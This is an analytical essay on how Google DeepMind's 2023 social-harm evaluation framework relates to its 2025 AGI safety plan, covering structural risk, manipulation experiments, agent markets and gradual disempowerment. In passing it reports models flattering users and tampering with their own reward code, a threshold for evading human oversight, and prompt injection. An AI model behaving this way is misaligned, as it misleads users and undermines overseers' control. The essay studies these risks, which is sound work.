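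Results in one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested only in the US, and only for changes in belief, could have missed this pattern.

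These results support the 2023 framework's argument that evaluators need to study people as well as models. They also changed what the company reported at a model's release, because the first findings appeared in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When Google DeepMind (2026) presented the larger study, it linked the research to the manipulation threshold, so evidence from human interaction had become part of a policy built on capability thresholds.

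The policy uses this evidence for a narrower purpose than Weidinger and colleagues had in mind. In every conversation, the researchers had given Gemini a hidden goal. This is a good way to test what a malicious operator could do with the model, but it provides little evidence about what happens to people who use Gemini to plan a meal or discuss their marriage. To learn that, researchers would have to follow ordinary users, as the 2023 framework recommended for effects such as emotional attachment.

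Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that their study only partially addresses the manipulation of groups and societies. They chose small, harmless outcomes because it would be unethical to do participants real harm, and because small effects on individuals may add up to a large effect on society. Whether they do depends on factors the experiment did not include. For example, if two campaigns used equally persuasive models on opposite sides of a referendum, their effects might largely cancel out, although both had manipulated voters. The researchers also did not test whether people could use the model to write propaganda for others to read.

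### Markets for AI agents

Shah and colleagues had largely deferred work on risks that build up across many AI systems. Two papers published later in 2025 address them. The first, *Virtual Agent Economies*, is about "sandbox economies", which are linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The paper uses "permeability" to mean how much such a market and the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be safe for outsiders but useless to them, so some permeability is unavoidable.

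Much of the paper's concern is that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too quickly for people to supervise. Guardrails therefore have to be in place beforehand, as the trading pause was in the stock market crash of 2010. Good guardrails can make a permeable market behave more like a sealed one, but they need supporting laws and technical infrastructure.

In December, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) applied the idea to AGI. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI could first appear as a group of agents that have complementary skills and can coordinate, but are not generally intelligent individually. Most safety research assumes that AGI will be a single system. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could test and align every agent separately and still miss what the group can do.

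As a remedy, they propose having agents deal with one another inside sandbox economies, under market rules that discourage collective harm. Records of transactions would allow audits, and agents would have reputations based on their past conduct. Human oversight would add further protection.

The restaurant example from the 2024 paper on assistants can illustrate how a market rule might work. Suppose again that 5,000 assistants want one of 500 tables. If each sends one request, each has a 10% chance. One assistant could raise its chance to about 19% by sending a second request. If a table is worth £10 to its user, that second request is worth about 90p. A charge of £1 for every request after the first would exceed that benefit, so the assistants would have no reason to flood the website.

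However, the rule would give richer or keener customers more of the tables. Someone who values the table at £50 would still pay the charge, because the second request would be worth about £4.50 to them. The rule also fails if assistants can avoid the charge by booking through another website. To prevent that, somebody would need authority over all the places where assistants can book.

The two papers weaken one reason for leaving structural risk out of a technical plan. Shah and colleagues said that such risks often need new norms or institutions. A market with built-in charges, records and reputations is an institution, and engineers can design much of it. But engineers cannot make every company's agents use it, so "Virtual Agent Economies" calls for legislation as well as technology.

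Both papers make proposals, which are much weaker evidence of safety than the manipulation study, in which researchers tested a model on people. A reputation system, for example, might fail if an agent with a bad record could return under a new name. Researchers could start by looking for such failures in small artificial markets, but those might not show what happens when agents from competing companies handle real money.

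The company has also published work on the wider economy. Julian Jacobs co-wrote both the paper "Distributional AGI Safety" and the DeepMind Institute's essay on economic disruption. The essay's policies are for societies to adopt, whereas a developer could build some of the paper's proposed market rules into its own agents.

### Structural risk in the 2026 framework

A year after the AGI safety paper excluded structural risk, Google used the term in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework when discussing models that can do machine learning research. Such models could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks and make misuse, misalignment and structural risks worse.

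The framework has two critical levels for this kind of research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI development substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google says structural risks may become severe at these levels.

This link is plausible because if AI progress took one year instead of five, legislators and schools would have much less time to adapt, even if every model did what its developer wanted. However, the framework's main responses are stronger security, limits on what a model can do, monitoring and alignment training. These would make it harder for a criminal to steal the model or for the model to evade control, but wouldn't give legislators more time if Google itself used a secure and well-behaved model to speed up its research.

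The safeguards apply when Google releases such a model and when it uses one internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. The framework sets no limit on how fast that research may go. For details of the safeguards, it refers readers to the chapters on misuse and misalignment in the AGI safety paper. It gives no such reference for structural risk, and its glossary does not define the term. The company therefore recognises structural risk as a possible consequence of a dangerous capability but has not adopted a separate plan for it.

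### What Google reports about new models

Google announced its new flagship model on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The company published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to Zvi's detailed review, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Most of the reported results belong to the capability layer. The company could not rule out that Argon was approaching a lower threshold for evading human oversight or, without safeguards, critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. According to Zvi, everyday safety improved. Argon invented facts less than a third as often as an earlier Gemini model, gave better answers about physical and mental health, and better resisted instructions hidden in material it read. But he found many of the scores hard to interpret and thought the company had sometimes compared Argon with whichever older model made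 it look better.

The assessment of manipulation comes closest to the human interaction layer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to it, including a section on independent external testing. The executive summary does not list manipulation among the thresholds the model may be approaching. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation. This fits the framework, which calls for stronger safeguards against a capability only when a model gets close to a threshold.

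Google also monitors how people use its models after release. According to Zvi, it looks for intentional misuse and can act against a user's account. This may stop a hacker, but Google would have to look for a different pattern, among people who had broken no rules, to discover that a model was making some of its users lonelier.

The report assesses misuse and loss of control, but has no separate section on employment, public trust or the environment. The closest it comes is an assessment of how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This partly qualifies as an assessment of systemic impact, because the 2023 framework counts changes within a single organisation, such as a hospital. But it is meant to show whether AI progress is getting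 dangerously fast, and would be a poor basis for conclusions about call centres or newspapers.

The model cards also focus on the product. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of essential information about a model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance. The limitations listed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card include invented facts, slow responses and dated knowledge. These warnings are useful to customers, but they concern how well the model works.

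The framework does not require anything broader. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable under the framework. The company says it addresses other risks through separate responsibility and safety practices, so staff may study social effects there. But a forecast of job losses of any size would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

The speed of releases makes systemic evaluation even harder. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, about three weeks apart. That is too short a time to measure one model's effect on employment, so researchers would have to follow the whole series for years.

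## Where the two approaches agree and where they conflict

Google DeepMind left structural risk out of its AGI safety plan, but many of the harms its researchers listed in 2021 are not structural. Sorting some of them into the four areas of the 2025 paper helps show what the exclusion removes.

### Four harms from the 2021 list

| Harm on the 2021 list | Area in 2025 | Reason | Within the plan's scope if severe? |
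|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Misalignment | The cause lies in the model or its training | Yes |
| Disinformation campaigns | Misuse | A user intends the harm and the developer does not | Yes |
| Bad medical advice the model did not know was bad | Mistake | The model lacked information about the outside world | No |
| Inequality from automation | Structural risk | No single employer or developer could prevent it | No |

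Shah and colleagues make the first placement themselves, using biased loan decisions as an example, and they discuss political persuasion by bad actors under misuse. The other two placements follow from their definitions.

Whether the medical case is a mistake or misalignment depends on what information the model had. Doctors often share important details by talking to each other, so an AI system that reads only the digital records might recommend a drug that the patient is allergic to. That would be a mistake. If the allergy was in the records and the model ignored it because its training had rewarded confident answers, the same advice would be misalignment.

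Half of these harms therefore fall in areas the plan covers. However, the plan is limited to severe harm, and one bank's biased decisions would not be severe enough to qualify. Better methods for overseeing and training models could also reduce ordinary bias.

Excluding structural risk leaves out the systemic side of social harm, but some social harms still fall under misuse or misalignment. Shah and colleagues count sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as misalignment. In one experiment they cite, a model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. A developer can try to train this out of its model, but the damage that millions of flattering assistants could do to public debate is closer to structural risk. The paper divides misinformation in the same way, with propaganda by bad actors under misuse and the strain on democracy under structural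 risk.

### How both papers can be right

The 2023 framework is about measurement, while the AGI safety paper is about technical steps a developer can take to prevent severe misuse and misalignment. The two don't contradict each other, because Shah and colleagues say that technical work is only half of what is needed to make AI safe.

Shah and colleagues' safety cases also make only a limited claim, that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. They borrow their general definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which defines it as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Weidinger and colleagues could accept that definition unchanged.

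Both papers give institutions outside the company the leading role on society-wide effects. That role is mostly to measure the effects in the 2023 paper, and to create the norms and institutions that could reduce them in the 2025 paper. These positions are compatible, but together they leave the company with a duty to help measure its effects on society and no plan for reducing the structural ones.

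The papers also agree on some practical matters. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to be separate from developers, and Shah and colleagues want the people who attack a model's safeguards to be separate from those who build them, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Shah and colleagues also recommend trials that measure how much an AI system helps a person carry out a dangerous task, which belong to the human interaction layer of the 2023 framework. Shah and colleagues expect to revise their capability thresholds repeatedly, because AI is one part of a society that is also adapting.

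The two approaches are compatible as long as nobody uses the results of a capability test to rule out structural harm. A developer can argue that its model is safe from a certain kind of misuse because the model lacks the necessary capability. This argument holds in most settings, since a model that knows nothing useful about pathogens is little help to a terrorist anywhere. Structural harm, however, may require no dangerous capability. Writing passable advertising copy is harmless, but if thousands of firms use AI to do it, copywriters could lose much of their income.

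### Context and components

The two approaches seem to conflict most over method. Weidinger and colleagues consider it inadequate to assess components one by one, because context determines whether an AI system is safe. Shah and colleagues ask whether changing a single person or system would have prevented a harm, which looks a lot like the approach the earlier paper rejected.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, Leveson's example of an interaction accident, was not structural by the 2025 test if the most likely explanation is right. Engineers needed to study the legs and the software together to find the danger, but they could have removed it by changing the software alone, for instance by making it ignore signals from the legs as they unfolded.

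The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that Weidinger and colleagues object to searching for dangers one component at a time, while Shah and colleagues ask where a remedy could work. Shah and colleagues have a category for structural risks because they recognise that some harms have no remedy in a single component.

The reply is limited because nobody can sort a harm correctly without knowing how it comes about. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI assistant that did well in tests, and medication errors rise. The assistant's layout may lead nurses to overlook its warnings, a problem its developer could fix. Or every hospital in the region may have dismissed pharmacists to keep its costs as low as its competitors', a problem no developer or single hospital could fix. Testing the model again would not distinguish these explanations, but observing the hospitals might. The 2025 sorting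 of harms therefore depends on the kind of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues called for in 2023.

Shah and colleagues accept most of this and make an exception only for misalignment on specific inputs. That exception is narrower than it sounds, because the setting in which a model is used determines which inputs it receives. For example, a model might be biased only when it assesses tenants, and evaluators might not think to test for that until they learned that landlords were using it.

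The problem also affects the areas the plan covers. Shah and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities will appear in advanced models from a few central developers, who can then restrict access. They acknowledge that such capabilities might instead arise from several easily copied components working together. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without the safeguards.

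### One framework or two

Weidinger and colleagues wanted researchers to assess social and extreme risks within one framework, because they thought generative AI was bringing the two closer together in timing and technology. The AGI safety paper separates them again by covering only severe harm.

This separation is partly justified, since a developer has to prepare for severe harm before it happens. But only the plans for prevention need to be separate, not the measurement. Evaluators can use one process to test a model for bias and for help with cyberattacks, as the company did with Gemini in 2024, and then pass the results to different teams.

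A stronger reason for keeping the two together is that a small harm may be an early form of a large one. Weidinger and colleagues argue that areas of risk persist but take new forms as AI systems become more capable. In the AGI safety paper, Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this view. Denison and colleagues trained AI systems in settings where they could exploit their instructions in minor ways, including by flattering users. Some of these systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their rewards. If a company treated flattery only as a social harm, its safety researchers could miss a warning about loss of control. One experiment with an occasional effect is limited evidence, but it is enough reason for teams with separate plans to share their results.

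### Kasirzadeh on accumulative risk

The AGI safety paper covers only severe harm, so it would exclude structural harms anyway if they were never severe. Shah and colleagues leave open whether their examples would be severe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She co-wrote the 2021 list, but in this paper she cites it as an example of how social and existential risks are usually separated.

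Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In the best-known thought experiment, someone asks a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys humanity to get the materials. With accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

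In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

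The cyberattack is misuse, and the AGI safety paper has measures against it. Stopping the attack would have prevented this collapse but left society just as vulnerable to the next shock. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a major shock each year, and that a resilient society fails to recover from one shock in a hundred and a fragile society from one in five. The annual risk of collapse is then 0.1% for the resilient society and 2% for the fragile one. If better safeguards halved the chance of a shock, the fragile society's risk would fall to 1%, still ten times the resilient society's risk without them.

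One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed by disrupting economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that humanity could not recover from one.

The other objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor society for warning signs, and suggests computer simulations to test the idea. She leaves open how to recognise when society is close to a critical threshold. Her paper describes a plausible mechanism but does not show how likely it is.

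### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a triggering event. Shah and colleagues cite the paper as an example of structural risk and explicitly place its subject out of scope.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Businesses need people as both workers and customers. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

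Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost all mental work. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that don't. Workers would lose income, and with it their influence as consumers. Young people would stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Citizens might try to protect themselves through politics, but AI companies would be using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

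In the milder version, people still live well, perhaps on government payments, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, people eventually cannot afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

This problem can arise without any AI system disobeying anyone. A purchasing system that does exactly what its owner wants still replaces the people who used to do the purchasing. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent the problem, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

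People who lost jobs to earlier technologies found new ones, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may not happen with AI. Earlier technologies, they say, automated narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI could also do the more complex work that people moved into. Their argument depends on this prediction about AI's capabilities. Shah and colleagues can't easily reject the prediction, because they are planning for AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults.

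It also seems likely that people would notice what was happening and resist. Jedlička (2026) centres a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues on this point in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that limits it, and so depict a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Expectations can also change the outcome. A rumour that a healthy bank will fail can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, voters who fear losing their jobs could restrict AI before it replaced them.

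The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that they might fail because their means of resistance would weaken at the same time. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But neither paper works out when opposition would succeed, which greatly affects how likely these outcomes are. Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe either, and warns that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

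### What this means for the severity limit

These arguments make it hard to rule out catastrophic structural harm, though they don't show that it is likely. Limiting the scope to severe harm therefore cannot justify excluding all structural risks. Shah and colleagues don't give that as their reason. They cite the variety of structural risks and the difficulty of addressing them.

How a company applies the limit still matters. Shah and colleagues define severe harms as "incidents" with serious enough consequences, a word that fits a sudden event better than a gradual trend. Suppose labour's share of the economy fell from 60% by one percentage point a year. No single year would look like a severe incident, but after 40 years the share would be 20%. A company that judged each year, or each new model, separately would never find severe harm; to find it, the company would have to judge where the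 trend was leading.

Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as slow enough that people could in principle counteract them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that having decades to act may not help if people's power to act is shrinking throughout. Shah and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI will automate research and accelerate its own progress, leaving very little time to notice new problems. If so, harms that now look slow might speed up too.

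When harm accumulates, a company that plans to observe and then mitigate has to start observing while each effect still looks minor. Kasirzadeh proposes central, international control for decisive risks and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. Each body would monitor one sector and share its findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), another classification of AI risks, gives some support to Google DeepMind's view of who has to act. It treats gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream of the developer, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's economic needs are met.

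### Who else holds the usage data

Governments can tax, regulate and support people who lose their jobs even if AI developers do nothing to reduce structural harm. But they may lack the evidence to do this well if developers also do not measure the effects of their AI, since companies may keep their usage records private. No single company has all of these records, because a bank or hospital that builds a service on a Google model may keep its own. But probably nobody outside Google has equally complete data on Google's own products.

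How much this matters depends on the harm. A labour ministry can see falling employment in its own statistics, and an electricity company can measure what a data centre consumes. Harms that develop in private conversations, such as emotional dependence, are much harder for outsiders to study.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether an AI companion makes teenagers lonelier. It can survey teenagers, including those who don't use the product, but many users will misremember how often they used it, and few will know when the company changed how it behaves. The company has records of both. It could also release a change to half its users first and compare the two groups. But it may not know whether its users have stopped seeing their friends.

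Researchers could ask volunteers to share their chat histories instead. This would help, but the people most dependent on a companion might be the least willing to share, in which case the results would understate the problem. A law could require companies to hand over records, but regulators would need to know what each company collects to request the right data. Privacy doesn't rule out all disclosure, since a company could publish hours of use by age group without revealing what anyone said.

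A company therefore gives up less by leaving the remedies for structural risk to others than by also declining to measure the risk. The AGI safety paper does not rule out measurement, and Google probably already has, through its monitoring for misuse, most of the data it would need to count the people who spend several hours a day talking to a chatbot.

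## Split between teams or change of view

There are four plausible explanations for why one company published two such different papers on safety. Its safety researchers may work in separate teams with separate remits. The company may have changed its mind between 2023 and 2025. The researchers may share one view but have answered two different questions. Or commercial or political pressure may have led the company to narrow its responsibilities. Each explanation predicts different evidence:

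| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Separate teams | Different authors, few citations between the papers, and social research that continues after April 2025 |
| A change of mind | Arguments against the earlier view, and social research that shrinks or stops |
| One view, two questions | Authors who treat the other subject as important, and some researchers who work on both |
| Outside pressure | A scope that narrows once the pressure begins, and omissions that save the company money or trouble |

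More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, separate teams could hold the same view, and managers under commercial pressure could give one team more influence than another.

### Who wrote what

None of the 13 authors of the 2023 framework signed the AGI safety paper, which has 30 authors. The company's other papers on social harms have authors in common with both:

| Paper | Authors | Shared with the 2023 framework | Shared with the AGI safety paper |
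|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 list of risks | 23 | 6 | 1 (Kenton) |
| 2024 paper on testing Gemini | 19 | 4 | 3 (Dafoe, Farquhar, Ho) |
| 2024 paper on AI assistants | 57 | 11 | 4 (Dafoe, Kenton, Krakovna, Krier) |

The number of authors the Gemini paper shares with the AGI safety paper depends on which author list is right. The list on the company's website omits Sebastian Farquhar and Lewis Ho, which would leave Allan Dafoe as the only shared author.

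The lack of shared authors between the framework paper and the AGI safety paper is weaker evidence of a split than it looks. If 200 people at the company wrote about AI safety and chance alone decided who wrote each paper, groups of 13 and 30 would have nobody in common about 11% of the time. With 2,000 possible authors, the figure would be about 82%. The paper on assistants is more telling, because 11 of the 13 framework authors helped write it. They clearly worked together often, and the AGI safety paper came from a different group.

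At least eight of the 30 AGI safety authors had already written with someone from the framework group, counting the papers in the table and "Alignment of Language Agents", a paper from earlier in 2021 on making language systems behave as people want. Zachary Kenton was its first author. His co-authors included Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who later co-wrote the 2023 framework, and Tom Everitt and Vladimir Mikulik, who later wrote the AGI safety paper with him.

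That collaboration also shows that the division between present and future harms was, at that point, at least partly between documents rather than between two groups of people. Weidinger and colleagues left risks from distant capabilities out of their 2021 list and referred readers to other works, including "Alignment of Language Agents". Weidinger and Gabriel had helped to write both that paper and the 2021 report.

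Dafoe had helped introduce the idea of structural risk six years before he signed a paper that excluded it, so he certainly understood what the paper was leaving out. The exclusion fits part of his earlier argument, since he and Remco Zwetsloot had looked to shared norms and institutions for remedies. But they had also wanted analysts to look for structural causes behind ordinary accidents and misuse, which is harder to do in a plan that treats structural risk as a separate area.

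It is unclear how much Dafoe influenced that decision. Shah and colleagues mark 23 people as core contributors, including Kenton and Sébastien Krier. Dafoe is one of six authors listed after them without that mark, and the paper does not describe what each person did. He may have shaped the page on structural risk, or advised on something else and accepted the scope others had chosen.

### What the AGI safety paper cites

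Shah and colleagues cite several hundred works, but not the 2021 list or the 2023 framework. They also do not cite the 2024 paper on testing Gemini, although three of them co-wrote it.

Shah and colleagues do cite other work by ten of the 13 framework authors, including the paper on AI assistants, a study by Arianna Manzini and others of when users should trust such assistants, and an essay on AI in science that Conor Griffin and Juan Mateos-Garcia co-wrote. They support their account of misuse with research by Nahema Marchal and others, which found that most publicly known cases involved manipulating information, for instance by using deepfakes to improve a politician's image or impersonating someone in a scam call.

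The missing citation is surprising because Shah and colleagues largely accept the framework's central argument about context. The framework would have been an obvious source on how to study the setting in which people use a model.

The AGI safety team probably knew about the framework. The team thanks Verena Rieser, who co-wrote the framework, for comments on a draft of its paper. Her comments are not public, so it is unclear whether she objected to the paper's scope, approved of it or commented only on another chapter. Her involvement shows that someone in the framework group saw the draft, but not that the group agreed with it.

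Citations in the opposite direction are also rare. Weidinger and colleagues cite "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", a 2023 paper whose authors include Farquhar and Marchal. None of the 22 people Weidinger and colleagues thank for feedback and contributions co-wrote the AGI safety paper.

The papers rarely cite each other, as one would expect if separate teams wrote them and drew on separate literatures. This is poor evidence of a change of mind, because researchers who had come to reject the framework would have had reason to mention it and explain why.

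### Teams and the gap between them

The papers' title pages give the authors' employer but not their teams. Other documents place Rohin Shah in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on technical approaches to existential risk, and Gabriel in the Ethics Research Team. By 2024, the company's review bodies were similarly divided, with a separate council for extreme risks.

These documents show that the company had separate groups with different jobs. It is reasonable to infer that these jobs determined the scope of each paper, but the documents don't establish it. A team assigned technical work on existential risk would naturally write a technical plan for severe harm, and would have less expertise in labour markets or public trust.

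If this is right, there should be problems that neither team covered, and there is at least one. Weidinger and colleagues left distant risks out of their 2021 list, and Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their 2025 paper. A gradual loss of human control over the economy is both distant and structural, so it was outside the scope of both papers. Researchers could believe the problem was serious and still assume that someone else was responsible for it.

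The division between teams does not fully explain the exclusion, however, because part of what Shah and colleagues excluded came from their own field. Other researchers use "multi-multi alignment" for the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people with different interests. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the literature has treated such concerns as part of alignment, but they classify most harms from failures of this kind as structural. An alignment team could have covered the subject, so they must have had some reason for excluding it besides its belonging to another team.

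People from both circles took up the problem later that year. Gabriel co-wrote the paper on virtual economies of AI agents, and Krier co-wrote the one that applied the idea to AGI safety. This makes it less likely that the company had permanently ruled out technical work on structural problems. The gap may only have reflected what each group was ready to write about in April 2025.

### Departures since 2021

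Several people who linked the two groups have left. The AGI safety paper cites an August 2024 piece by Geoffrey Irving on safety cases at the British government's AI Safety Institute. Irving had co-written both the 2021 list and "Alignment of Language Agents". The paper also cites a January 2025 post on the blog of Anthropic, a rival company, co-written by Jonathan Uesato, another author of the 2021 list. According to a note on the title page, Mikulik did his work on the paper while at Google DeepMind, which implies that he had since left.

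With fewer people who had worked on both subjects, the two groups may have talked to each other less. But there is no sign that the company shut down its social research by letting people go. Weidinger co-wrote the company's 2026 study of manipulation, and Gabriel was still publishing there in late 2025. People left both groups, and researchers change jobs for many reasons, including better offers.

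The larger reorganisation was the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023. The framework came out six months later, so the merger alone cannot explain any change in the company's view between the framework and the AGI safety paper. The merger could have had a delayed effect, for example by gradually moving staff towards products, but it is not possible to tell from the author lists whether it did.

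### Whether the company changed its mind

The company can only have changed its mind if its leaders once held the framework's view. Weidinger and colleagues do not present the framework as a decision by those leaders. A guide at the front for different kinds of reader refers "people steering AI labs" to the evaluation gaps and the roles of different actors. It reads as advice to people with power over AI companies, presumably including the researchers' own managers.

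The company followed some of the framework's advice. By 2024, its evaluators were withholding the prompts for certain Gemini tests from the developers. But following the advice on testing does not commit the company to everything else in the framework, such as studying how its products affect society.

The AGI safety paper contains no retraction either. Shah and colleagues limit themselves to severe risks "even though other risks are also important". They explain why they leave structural risk to others, but do not argue that evaluators should stop studying people and society.

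Google DeepMind's actions after April 2025 fit a change of view even less well. It added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework and published large experiments with human participants. If it had decided that social research was irrelevant to safety, it would have had little reason to fund those experiments or connect them to its main safety policy.

The best evidence for a change of view is that social and extreme risks were first treated together and later separately. Weidinger and colleagues wanted a shared framework in 2023, and the 2024 paper on Gemini warned against working in silos. A year later, three of its authors signed a plan that covered only severe harm. They may have changed their view, but it is equally possible that they still wanted the groups to cooperate on testing and saw no conflict between that and a separate plan for prevention.

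Priorities could also have changed without any change in belief. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that very capable AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, which developers can put into practice quickly whenever necessary. They therefore favour measures that fit into the way companies already train models. New laws and institutions usually take years. Someone who came to expect powerful AI sooner might still think these essential but spend the next year on measures that a laboratory can adopt by itself.

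Testing this would require knowing how many staff and how much computing power the company gave each group before and after 2025. A list of publications is a poor substitute, because one large experiment may use more of both than ten essays, and a paper can appear long after the company has moved its authors to other work.

### One view applied to two questions

The papers are compatible on most points, as their different aims would suggest. The other topics that Shah and colleagues left out also support this explanation. They set aside the science of deep learning and agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies the nature of goal-directed systems, because they were not yet confident that this work would add value soon. They also postponed work on how an AI system's goals might drift over time. None of these subjects belongs to social research, and the omissions all reflect a focus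 on what a developer can do to its models and the controls around them within a few years.

On this reading, structural risk was one of several subjects that did not suit the question, however seriously the researchers took it.

Almost any two papers that do not contradict each other could come from one view applied to two questions, so their consistency is only weak support for this explanation. A better test is whether one paper directs readers to the other for the subject it leaves out. Weidinger and colleagues did this in 2021 by sending readers to the safety literature. Shah and colleagues cited outside work on structural risk, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, but not their own company's framework for studying effects on society.

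The company's blog post partly filled this gap by linking to research on bias and harmful content, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that colleagues had proposed a way to measure some of the harms it excluded. If the two papers were parts of a joint plan, their authors did little to connect them. More likely, separate groups with broadly compatible views each wrote about what they knew best.

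### The 2025 revision of Google's AI principles

Google gave people good reason to suspect outside pressure when it revised its 2018 AI principles on 4 February 2025, two months before the AGI safety paper came out. It removed a list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The new principles still mention social responsibility, human rights and human oversight. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, partly attributed the revision to global competition for leadership in AI.

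The revision shows that Google was willing to drop a public promise in a competitive market. It also partly overlaps with the AGI safety paper, in which Shah and colleagues cite AI surveillance that helps dictatorships survive as an example of structural risk. Google stopped ruling out some kinds of surveillance shortly before its researchers left this problem out of their safety plan.

But the old principles restricted what Google itself would build or sell, whereas structural risk, under the counterfactual test, covers harms that one actor's restraint would not have been enough to prevent. Google could have kept its promise on surveillance and still left structural risk to governments, or dropped the promise and still paid for research on structural risk. The revision contains no instructions about what researchers should leave out of a safety paper.

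The dates are inconclusive. Shah and colleagues give "late October 2024" as the time of writing in a passage on forecasts, so they had started more than three months before Google revised its principles. This counts against the idea that the revision prompted the paper. However, they also cite "Gradual Disempowerment", which appeared in January 2025, and place its subject out of scope. They were therefore still working on their treatment of structural risk in the weeks around the revision, and could have narrowed the scope then.

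A draft from 2024 would be strong evidence of late pressure if it had a chapter of remedies for structural risk, and strong evidence against it if it already had the final paper's scope. Companies seldom publish such drafts, and the final paper is consistent with either possibility.

### Disputes over safety reporting

Google also faced criticism for how it reported its safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments on AI safety.

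These disputes suggest that a fast release schedule could delay safety reporting. They are weaker evidence about structural risk, because the missing information mainly concerned model tests, the kind of evaluation that the AGI safety paper recommends. It is unclear why commercial pressure would have led the company to keep duties in the paper that it had trouble carrying out on time, but leave out structural risk, on which it had made few firm promises.

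A vaguer paper would have better served a company that only wanted fewer obligations. Shah and colleagues propose security measures that they acknowledge are often costly and can slow both development and deployment. They also call for common standards, and their co-author Shane Legg said publicly that AGI should be regulated.

Still, the paper suits a company that intends to keep building more capable AI. Shah and colleagues argue at length that AGI could improve health, education and living standards, and that giving up these benefits would require significant evidence. They chose their approach partly to avoid losing the benefits without good reason. Some remedies for structural risk could conflict with that aim. For example, a society might decide to slow the adoption of AI until displaced workers had found other jobs, which would cost Google sales even if its models were safe from misuse.

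Pressure can be indirect. Suppose a researcher can write either about better monitoring of models or about limits on how fast companies should automate jobs. If she expects managers to approve the first paper quickly and argue over the second for a year, she may choose the first without anyone asking her to. Hiring many machine learning researchers and few economists could have a similar effect. Both are plausible in any large company, but author lists and publication dates would look much the same either way.

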